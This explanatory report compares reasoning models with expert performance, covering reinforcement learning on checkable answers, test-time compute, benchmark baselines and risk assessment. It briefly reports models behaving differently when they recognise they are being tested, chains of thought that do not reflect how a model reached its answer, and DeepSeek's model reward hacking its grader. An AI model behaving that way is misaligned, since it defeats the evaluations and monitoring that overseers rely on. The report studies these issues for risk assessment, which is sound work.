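# Reasoning models and expert human performance: the evidence across professions and its use in risk assessment

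## What reasoning models are and what "expert level" can mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models became available to the public in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Google, DeepSeek and other developers had their own within about a year. Scores on hard mathematics, programming and science exams rose sharply, and developers and researchers increasingly compared the models with qualified people, including scientists with doctorates, physicians and competition programmers. Companies and governments now also use these comparisons to judge how much harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it worked with too little supervision.

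### From language models to reasoning models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers (the weights) over billions or trillions of examples to improve its predictions. A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into something people can use, such as an assistant that follows instructions. The finished model writes its answer in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. A model that states its conclusion first has therefore produced it without any written working, and the rest of the answer tends to justify that conclusion.

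By 2022, users had found a partial remedy, which was to add an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison traces this trick to a paper of May 2022 and suggests viewing o1 as a specialised extension of the trick. OpenAI added training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement of o1, reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, taught the model to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change course when an approach was failing. The text that a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought.

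*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning training immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then interpreted each line to fit that answer (the cube is white, but it looks dark in coffee). A reasoning model first considered the lines one by one and proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It rejected the pencil and the candle because height and drowning have little to do with how people make or use them, and answered "a coffee bean".

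All this writing uses computation each time the model is run. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training, and it can change a score a great deal. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, the same o1 model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. A claim about what a reasoning model can do is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation used, and measured ability can keep rising after training ends.

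The gains were also limited to certain kinds of task from the start. OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and its earlier model, GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it in some ordinary writing and language tasks.

Whether any of this should be called "reasoning" is disputed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025; First Key Update, October 2025) uses the word for an observable change in how models produce answers, and leaves open whether they reason in a deeper sense. It cites one study in which reasoning models failed on every problem above a certain complexity, even with ample computation, and another in which performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. A comparison with experts can probably leave the philosophical question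 open, but it must consider whether models can apply what they know when a problem is presented differently. A tax adviser who knows the rules can still apply them when a client describes the facts in an unfamiliar way, and a high test score does not guarantee that a model can.

### Four things "expert level" can mean

Most comparisons between models and people begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Comparing a model with experts also requires an expert baseline, which is the measured performance of qualified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. OpenAI obtained one for o1 by recruiting people with doctorates to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model scored higher than they did. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, only better at some problems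 that a PhD holder should be able to solve. The model's accuracy also varied by subject. With a single attempt per question, o1 got about 93% of the physics questions right and about 65% of the chemistry questions.

The caution is easy to lose because "matches experts" can mean at least four different things. The invented cases below use a tax accountant as an example.

The weakest claim concerns exam questions. Suppose a model scores higher than the average of a few hundred accountants on a multiple-choice exam, where each question describes a taxpayer's circumstances and offers four answers, one of them correct. This is evidence that the model can recall tax rules and apply them to stated facts. But whoever wrote the exam has already done a large part of an accountant's work by deciding which facts matter and making sure that none is missing. The average can also mislead, because an accountant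 who handles only inheritances will lose marks on questions about shipping companies, which are irrelevant to their work.

A stronger claim is that a single piece of the model's work is as good as an expert's. Suppose a partner gives the same file to the model and to an accountant, and asks each for a memo advising a client who is about to move abroad. Experienced colleagues read both without knowing who wrote which, and rate the model's memo as equal or better. This test also covers judgement about what to include and how to explain it. It still depends on someone having assembled the file, and on the colleagues noticing errors. A hurried reader may miss that a well-written memo relies on a ruling that does not exist. A client will also care more about one disastrous memo than about the average quality of twenty.

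"Expert level" can also mean completing long projects reliably. Preparing the annual return for a company with several subsidiaries takes weeks. The ledgers disagree, an invoice is missing, and in the third week the client mentions a property sale. Small error rates add up over many steps. If a project has 100 steps and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time but never corrects a mistake, only about 37% of projects will be free of errors. Accountants make mistakes too, but they finish their projects because they notice that the totals don't match and look for the reason. The ability to recover from errors therefore matters as much as accuracy on each step.

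An accountant's whole job also includes deciding which clients to take on, phoning a client whose figures look odd, remembering last year's dispute with the tax office, training junior staff, and signing the return and taking responsibility for it. Researchers could in principle test some of the skills involved, but the job also depends on legal standing and trust, which a model would not gain by giving better answers. A firm might also cut staff without any model doing the whole job, if it reorganised the work so that fewer people could check more memos. "Can the model replace an accountant?" is therefore a poor way to ask what the model can do.

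Evidence for one of these claims is at best weak evidence for the next. A developer that reports an exam result may have good reason to expect its model to write good memos, but it has not shown that the model does, and it has shown very little about the annual return.

### The findings of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest official review of these capabilities. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 independent experts who contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers.

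Its First Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, attributed most of the progress in the year to October 2025 to training models to work step by step and giving them more computation at the time of use. Earlier advances had come mainly from building larger models. Several models reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, solving five of six under competition-like conditions. The best models solved over 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, up from about 40% in late 2024 and almost none at the start of that year. Scientists were using models to review literature and help design laboratory protocols.

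The programming figure is probably too high. One analysis in the Key Update found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the SWE-bench problems, compared with at most 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks, which suggests that the models had memorised part of the test during training. Results on realistic work were also much lower than the exam results. In a simulated customer-service department, the best agents, which are models equipped to use tools and act over several steps, completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. In a simulated small software company they completed 30%, and on open-ended web errands such as planning a trip the best model succeeded 12% of the time. The exam and workplace figures come from separate studies, not from one set of models tested on both, so they do not measure the gap for any particular model, and percentages like these go out of date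 quickly. The Key Update concluded only that a strong benchmark score does not guarantee reliable performance in practical use.

The 2026 edition, published in February, reached the same conclusion on wider evidence. By then, leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in a growing range of professional and scientific subjects, and could pass licensing examinations in law and medicine. Bengio and colleagues still describe the systems' overall abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at a difficult task and fail at one that looks simpler. Models that answered graduate-level science questions miscounted the objects in a picture. Irrelevant information in a mathematics problem could lower accuracy significantly, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's entire task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in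 the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

According to the 2026 edition, the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person just over two hours, but they reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The length of project that a model can "do" thus depends heavily on how much failure the user will accept, and a firm filing tax returns would accept very little. Bengio and colleagues also reported broad expert agreement that systems could not carry out projects lasting several days on their own.

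That last finding is a judgement about late 2025, since the edition covers evidence published before December of that year. It estimates that the length of task agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, a rate that would more than triple the two-hour figure within a year. Unevenness should outlast any particular limit, as should what the 2026 edition calls the "evaluation gap", the tendency of systems to do better in tests before release than in actual use. One reason for the gap is that a model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how well a person works with it. Experienced programmers in one trial took 19% longer on complex coding tasks with AI assistance, although they believed it was speeding them up.

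### Misuse risk and autonomy risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to cause harm, for instance by having it write malicious software or explain how to grow a pathogen. The person intends the harm, and the model provides knowledge or labour that the person lacks.

Autonomy risk is the risk from a model that acts for long periods without adequate human direction, including one that does AI research. Harm can occur without anyone intending it, through actions that no one requested or stopped in time.

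The Key Update connected the advances in step-by-step problem solving to both. Its first example of misuse came from biology, where one study found that language models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94% of the specialists who took the same test. This is an exam result in the sense used above, and Bengio and colleagues noted continuing disagreement about whether the ability would help a realistic attacker much. While this remained unresolved, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had reached the capability thresholds in their safety policies, the levels of ability at which those policies require more protection.

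In cyber security, the evidence was closer to real-world practice. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61%. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, and the Key Update did not settle which side would gain more. It also reported that criminal and state-linked groups were already using models to analyse known weaknesses and write code for hacking tools, though models still had serious trouble carrying out a full attack without human guidance.

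Autonomy risk depends partly on oversight. A supervisor has fewer chances to step in when a model works through many steps alone. Under laboratory conditions, some models also recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently, which makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in use. Supervisors can get some help from reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI said it kept o1's raw chain of thought away from users and out of certain kinds of training partly because it wanted an unaltered record that it could later monitor for signs of manipulation. Research cited in the Key Update has since shown that the written steps do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the record is useful but not conclusive. The 2026 edition judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether but were improving in relevant ones, such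 as autonomous operation.

Models' uneven abilities affect the risks of misuse and autonomy differently. Someone planning a tax fraud who already has the shell companies and the nerve may need only a good memo on one obscure relief, even if the model would have botched the annual return. So a result on a single exam or piece of work can be alarming for misuse if it covers the part that the person could not do. A model running such a fraud by itself through a whole tax year would have to get past every step at which models tend to fail, or recover from the failure. The most important evidence for autonomy therefore comes from long projects, where the 2025 models were weakest and a high exam score is least informative.

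## How training on checkable answers raised performance, and in which subjects

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model produces during training, and a large training run produces millions of answers, too many for people to mark. Developers of reasoning models therefore turned to problems whose answers a program can mark, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks where the software can be tested. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

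### Learning from a checked answer

OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a base model, one that had only been pre-trained. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. A program compared the answer with the known result, or ran the code against test cases, and gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model also received a reward for putting its working and its answer in marked places, but neither reward depended on whether the working was sound. The training algorithm then adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, a total of more than five million attempts.

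How strongly an attempt counts depends on how the other attempts at the same question turned out. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group of attempts. If the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With only one right attempt in eight, that attempt's advantage would be about +2.65, because the formula gives more weight to a rare success. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time. To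 keep training stable, the method also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself.

The model trained in this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, the high-school contest that OpenAI had also used. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although nobody had told it to write more, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. This self-checking may not have come from this training alone, because the base model had already seen plenty of worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written.

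### Longer reasoning and more attempts

After training, a model can use extra test-time compute in two ways. It can write a longer chain of thought, which gives it room to test an idea and drop it, or it can make several separate attempts. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly as the model spent more time thinking, but the chart's compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the amount of compute.

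The benefit of repeated attempts depends on the model's chance of solving each problem. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right is about 97% (1 − 0.9^32). However, a model that scores 10% on a whole test may not have a 10% chance on every problem. It could always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case 32 attempts would not raise its score.

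When a model produces many answers, someone also has to recognise the right one. A programmer can run the tests on 32 candidate programs and keep the one that passes, but a client who receives 32 tax memos, of which about three are sound, gains little unless someone can identify the sound ones.

OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and measured how much selecting which programs to submit improved its score. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many more programs than that, chose among them using test cases and a learned scoring function, and earned 213 points. Choosing at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal mark, without any selection beyond the contest's own marking.

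When there is no marker to check the answers, the usual substitute is to take the most common answer from several attempts. This vote helps when the model's errors are scattered, but not when it keeps making the same one. Voting among 64 attempts improved o1's score on the AIME, but on the biology questions in GPQA Diamond it scored 68%, compared with 69% for a single attempt.

### Which subjects gained most

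In subjects where answers can be checked automatically, the check supplies the reward in training and can also pick out the right attempt afterwards. DeepSeek chose training questions that its programs could mark. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the mathematics training covered only problems that end in a number, expression or equation. Among the science questions, health and medicine were grouped with other topics in a remainder that made up 7.3%, and law had no category of its own.

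OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is now a historical record, but it shows the gains by subject unusually clearly. These are OpenAI's figures for a single attempt at each question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
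| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

In programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, against the 11th for GPT-4o.

Checkable answers can explain only part of the difference between subjects. A program can mark a biology question in GPQA as easily as a physics question, yet the gain in physics was more than four times as large. The most likely reason is that many physics problems require a long derivation, in which a model can make mistakes and correct them, while biology questions more often depend on a fact that the model has or hasn't learned. Scores on MMLU had little room to improve in any case.

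The gain disappeared in writing. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in OpenAI's blind comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o, people preferred the older model's answers to requests for "personal writing". DeepSeek's results show a sharper contrast between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, which were both built from the same base model. R1-Zero scored about twice as high on the AIME (77.9% against 39.2%), but only 24.7 against V3's 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. The low score suggests that millions of attempts at checkable problems did not teach R1-Zero to give generally useful answers. It does not mean that mathematics training damaged the model's writing, because V3 had received the usual training for an assistant and R1-Zero had not.

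The check must also be quick. Testing a fix to a large program takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-benchVerified, only about seven percentage points more than V3.

### Detective stories and hidden buttons

Two studies from 2026 compared models with people on tasks that look much less like the training problems. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted the detective board game of the same name. Players receive the evidence in a case bit by bit and answer open questions in their own words. An automatic grader, validated against human assessors, marked the answers. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the lowest quarter of the human group to roughly the top 5%. About half of the rise came steadily from one release to the next, and the other half came in a jump that coincided with the arrival of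 reasoning models.

So the benefit seems to extend to ordinary prose, at least when the question has a definite answer, as in a detective story. The jump is weaker evidence about the training itself, because models from different releases also differ in other ways. Leelawat and Griffin also found that the models did worse, relative to people, on the longer cases, even though all the cases were only 1,900 to 4,000 words long. Reasoning models had an advantage in the early stages, when there was little evidence.

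*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game to measure how well players choose which evidence to gather and how well they interpret it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the biased one. Because the ideal strategy is known exactly, the researchers could divide a player's shortfall from it into sampling loss, which comes from pressing uninformative buttons, and inference loss, which comes from drawing a worse conclusion than the evidence allowed.

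Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models with both low and high reasoning effort. People named the right button in about 61% of games, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Ideal play would have achieved 67.8%, and guessing 25%. More reasoning reduced the loss from drawing poor conclusions (inference loss) by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from choosing poorly what to press (sampling loss) by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to press. That difference was statistically significant in all but one of the conditions tested.

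Too little thinking does not readily explain this result, because one openly available model wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text) when deciding which button to press, but only 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its final answer. The game is very different from professional work, and the 46 people who played all their games were not specialists in a relevant field. Still, the result fits the way these models learn. A contest problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so training on such problems gives a model practice in using evidence but almost none in asking for it, as an accountant must do when a client forgets to mention a property sale.

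### Does the training create new ability?

None of this shows whether the training teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly does not. They compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula used to calculate the 97% above.

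Models trained on checkable answers did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

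Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves given many attempts. In an invented example, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 97% of the problems on average, and the trained model only half.

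A model that gives hundreds of numerical answers will sometimes get the right one by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working by hand for the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The base and trained models had each solved 25 of these. The base model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have written them.

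Distillation, however, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model has written, raised results above the base model's at every number of attempts. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe thus applies to models that learn from their own attempts. The advantage formula makes such a limit plausible, because when every attempt in a group fails, there is nothing to reinforce.

One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposes a stricter measure than pass@k, giving credit only when both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. It concludes that the training does encourage correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues could still be right about the limit, because a model may reason soundly more often without solving any problems it couldn't solve before training.

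Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a more damaging objection in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training typically uses about eight attempts per question. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, which makes the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) effectively 100%. Further training on that question cannot improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so lower pass@256 on other questions. When the researchers trained a mathematics model for 20 passes through the same problems, the last 15 passes raised single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fall in pass@256 is therefore to be expected whether or not the model has also learned something new.

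Chen and colleagues then tested directly whether training adds new ability. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in ordinary training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on questions the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This requires a method that can learn from failures alone, which DeepSeek's formula cannot do. The losses also matter in practice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the problems a trained model forgets are often borderline ones, where repeated attempts and a good check would have found the answer. The evidence for this comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

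Yue and colleagues did not rule out that much longer training would change the result, and several replies build on this. The best known, ProRL (2025), argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model found no complete solution to a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after training in stages.

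Results like these are hard to interpret because a solution that looks new may have been in the pre-training text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by pre-training a small model from scratch on an invented language of symbols. The language's rules replace a symbol with a string, or the string with the symbol, so "dff", for instance, shrinks to "b". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within a fixed amount of text. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts.

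With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues could see how the model improved because they could check every step against the rules. At first it only became better at applying single rules, so stopping early would have shown little more than improvement in skills it already had. From about the 5,000th round it began to merge several rules into one valid move, and by about the 12,500th these merged moves outnumbered the single-rule ones.

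A copy of the model trained to imitate only its own successful attempts improved faster at first and then stalled, because it also copied the useless or invalid steps in those attempts. Comparing successes with failures, as the advantage formula does, removed many of these steps. The main result also held for a language model with about four billion parameters that learned to simplify logic circuits.

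Pre-training still seems to determine which skills reinforcement learning can combine. In an experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), models had learned to reason either only forwards or only backwards through a problem. Reinforcement learning raised their scores on harder problems to about 60% and 50% respectively, where they plateaued. A model that knew both strategies did better, because the training could select the one that suited each problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) goes further and concludes that training changes what a model writes but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that combining sub-tasks a model can already solve produces lines of reasoning that the base model did not have. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that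 training mainly selects among existing solutions where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do.

The disagreement is partly about the word "ability". If a base model would write a certain solution once in 10,000 attempts, some can say it already had the ability, and others that it lacked the ability for any practical purpose. The survey seems about right that ordinary training runs mostly make existing skills reliable, while long or carefully targeted ones can combine known steps into procedures that the base model practically never produced. The clearest demonstrations of such new procedures come from small models and artificial puzzles, so it is uncertain how much of the progress in commercial models they explain.

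For someone who asks a question once, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 90% is a large improvement whatever its cause. The dispute matters more for judging what a malicious user could do with a model, because a score based on single attempts can understate what someone could get from the same model by trying repeatedly, provided they can recognise a result that works.

### Rewards without an answer key

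Legal memos, treatment plans and short stories have no answer key. One way to extend the method to such work is a rubric-based reward. Someone writes a list of criteria for each task, and a grading model decides which ones an answer meets. For a tax memo, the criteria might be that it identifies the relevant relief, gives the filing deadline and cites only real rulings. The share of criteria met becomes the reward r in the advantage formula, and the rest of the training can proceed as before.

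Rewards are less reliable when a model grades the answers than when a program checks them. A program that compares two numbers is hard to exploit, but a grading model may give credit for a confident tone or miss that a ruling is invented. According to the survey of reward design, the choice of algorithm matters less than the quality of the reward signal and the base model. DeepSeek had trouble with a simpler grader, which gave each answer a single score for helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another DeepSeek model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward kept rising during training while performance on programming problems fell. The model had learned to get high scores from the grader rather than to give better answers, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek then used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of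 training.

That final stage apparently improved open-ended answers a great deal. R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a similar test. But language models judge both tests, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the rankings for its grader, so part of the gain may reflect such judges' preferences. Votes by people are better evidence. In January 2025, after an adjustment for length and formatting, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers. But that ranking covers requests of every kind, and most voters were presumably not lawyers or doctors checking work in their own field.

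A rubric should be harder to exploit than a single score for helpfulness, because each criterion is narrower. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought to include, so a memo that meets every criterion may still be wrong about something nobody listed. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the standard method as "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks" and instead has models learn to reason from expert demonstrations. This removes the need for an automatic check but requires good expert work, which in law and medicine is expensive and often confidential.

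## How a test score becomes a comparison with experts

Researchers mostly use four designs to compare models with experts, and the design determines what the result can mean. They compare the model's accuracy with the experts' average, rank the model among human contestants, have judges compare anonymous pieces of work, or mark the work against a list of criteria.

### Four designs

Researchers give experts and a model the same questions and count the right answers to compare their accuracy. This test is easy to repeat when a new model comes out, and it works well if each question has one correct answer. But the experts' score is an average over many people and topics, so a model can beat that average while knowing less about every topic than the people who specialise in that topic.

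Contests provide their own human comparison group, and a model's rank shows where it falls among people of varying ability. OpenAI gave o1 a rating of 1,673 and GPT-4o a rating of 808 on the scale used by Codeforces, a programming-contest website. On this scale, a player who leads by d points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of encounters, so o1 should beat GPT-4o more than 99% of the time. However, the human group consists of people who chose to enter, so the 89th percentile of Codeforces competitors is not the same as the 89th percentile of professional programmers.

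A model's rank also depends on whether it followed the contestants' rules. OpenAI announced that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, but that claim rests on the score o1 earned when a program ranked 1,000 attempts, and a student gets only one. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 placed at the 49th percentile under the contest's rules and passed the gold-medal mark only when it was allowed extra submissions.

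When a task has no single right answer, judges can compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing who produced which. GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, uses this method. Researchers often report the result as a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which judges rate the model's work as good as or better than the expert's. A model can reach a rate of 50% while losing more often than it wins. For example, if judges prefer the model's memo in 30 comparisons out of 100, prefer the accountant's in 50 and call 20 a tie, the model's win-or-tie rate is 50%. The rate also doesn't show how bad the losing memos were.

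Rubric scoring checks a long answer against a list of requirements, the kind developers also use as a training reward, and shows which ones it met. But meeting 63% of the criteria does not make a memo 63% as good as an expert's. To compare a model's memos with experts' memos, researchers must have experts do the same tasks and have the same grader score their work with the same rubric. Even then, an accountant may lose points for leaving out something any colleague would take for granted.

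### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions on which OpenAI tested o1, shows how much a comparison with experts depends on the human score used. Its 198 multiple-choice questions are the hardest part of a larger collection called GPQA. Two scores for experts are in circulation. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, from a company that runs its own tests of models, gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. The other score is that of the people with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited in 2024. OpenAI left it out of its announcement, but Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a press report in which the company puts it at just under 70%.

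The lower figure, 65%, may not describe the Diamond questions. According to LLM Reference's *GPQA*, an unofficial list of results, the whole collection was meant to be so hard that experts with internet access would score below 67%, which suggests that the 65% refers to the whole collection. Experts could score higher or lower on a subset. If whoever picked the Diamond questions favoured those that specialists agreed on and outsiders got wrong, specialists would do better on Diamond than on the rest, and 65% would understate their ability.

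OpenAI did have people answer the Diamond questions, but its announcement describes them only as experts with PhDs. It omits how many there were, how long they had, what they could look up and what they were paid. A chemist with two hours, a textbook and a bonus for each right answer could score very differently from one who rushes through the questions in an evening for a flat fee.

A doctorate is also much narrower than a test of three sciences. Suppose that a fifth of the physics questions fall within a physicist's own specialty, and that she gets 90% of those right and 60% of the others. Her overall score is 66%. Five such physicists whose specialties together covered all the questions would score 90% if each question went to the right specialist. Either figure could count as expert performance in physics. A model that scores 75% has beaten the typical physicist working alone, but it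 may still do worse on questions about lasers than someone who studies them. Its breadth is a real advantage, but "better than experts" suggests that it beats specialists in their own fields.

Models now score far above both human figures. In 2024, with one attempt at each question, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 77.3%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 96.0% for that model. The same table lists 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 94.6% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 96.3% and 96.1% in its own runs. In October, LLM Reference put Google's Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead with 96.4%.

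These differences are too small to rank the models. If the 198 questions are a sample from all the questions that someone might have asked, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. For Astra this is √(0.96 × 0.04/198), or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 93% to 99%. Astra's lead over Sol amounts to about three questions. Astra missed only about eight in all, and a few faulty answers in the key could change the order of the leading models. The test has reached saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best models.

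Chance cannot explain Astra's lead over the experts. If the experts scored 70%, with one answer to each question, their standard error would be about 3.3 points, and Astra's 26-point lead is more than seven times the combined error. o1's lead over the same experts, the result that first made news, was much less certain. It was seven or eight points with a combined error of about 4.4, which falls short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors. This calculation is rough because o1 and the experts answered the same questions. A question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result, but OpenAI's announcement does not include the data for one.

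There is less reason to doubt the models' scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran the test itself and compared its results with those the developers reported. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. For Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 2, Epoch's scores were also within one standard error of the developers', and its score for Mistral Large 2 was higher than Mistral's own.

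### Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA Diamond's human baseline is poorly documented, and Humanity's Last Exam has none. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm are closed, according to recent research into medieval pronunciation.

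To attract such questions, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, from which reviewers with graduate degrees selected in two rounds. At launch GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design. The organisers had removed questions that models could answer but kept questions that most experts could not answer, so the launch scores could not show how far models were behind people.

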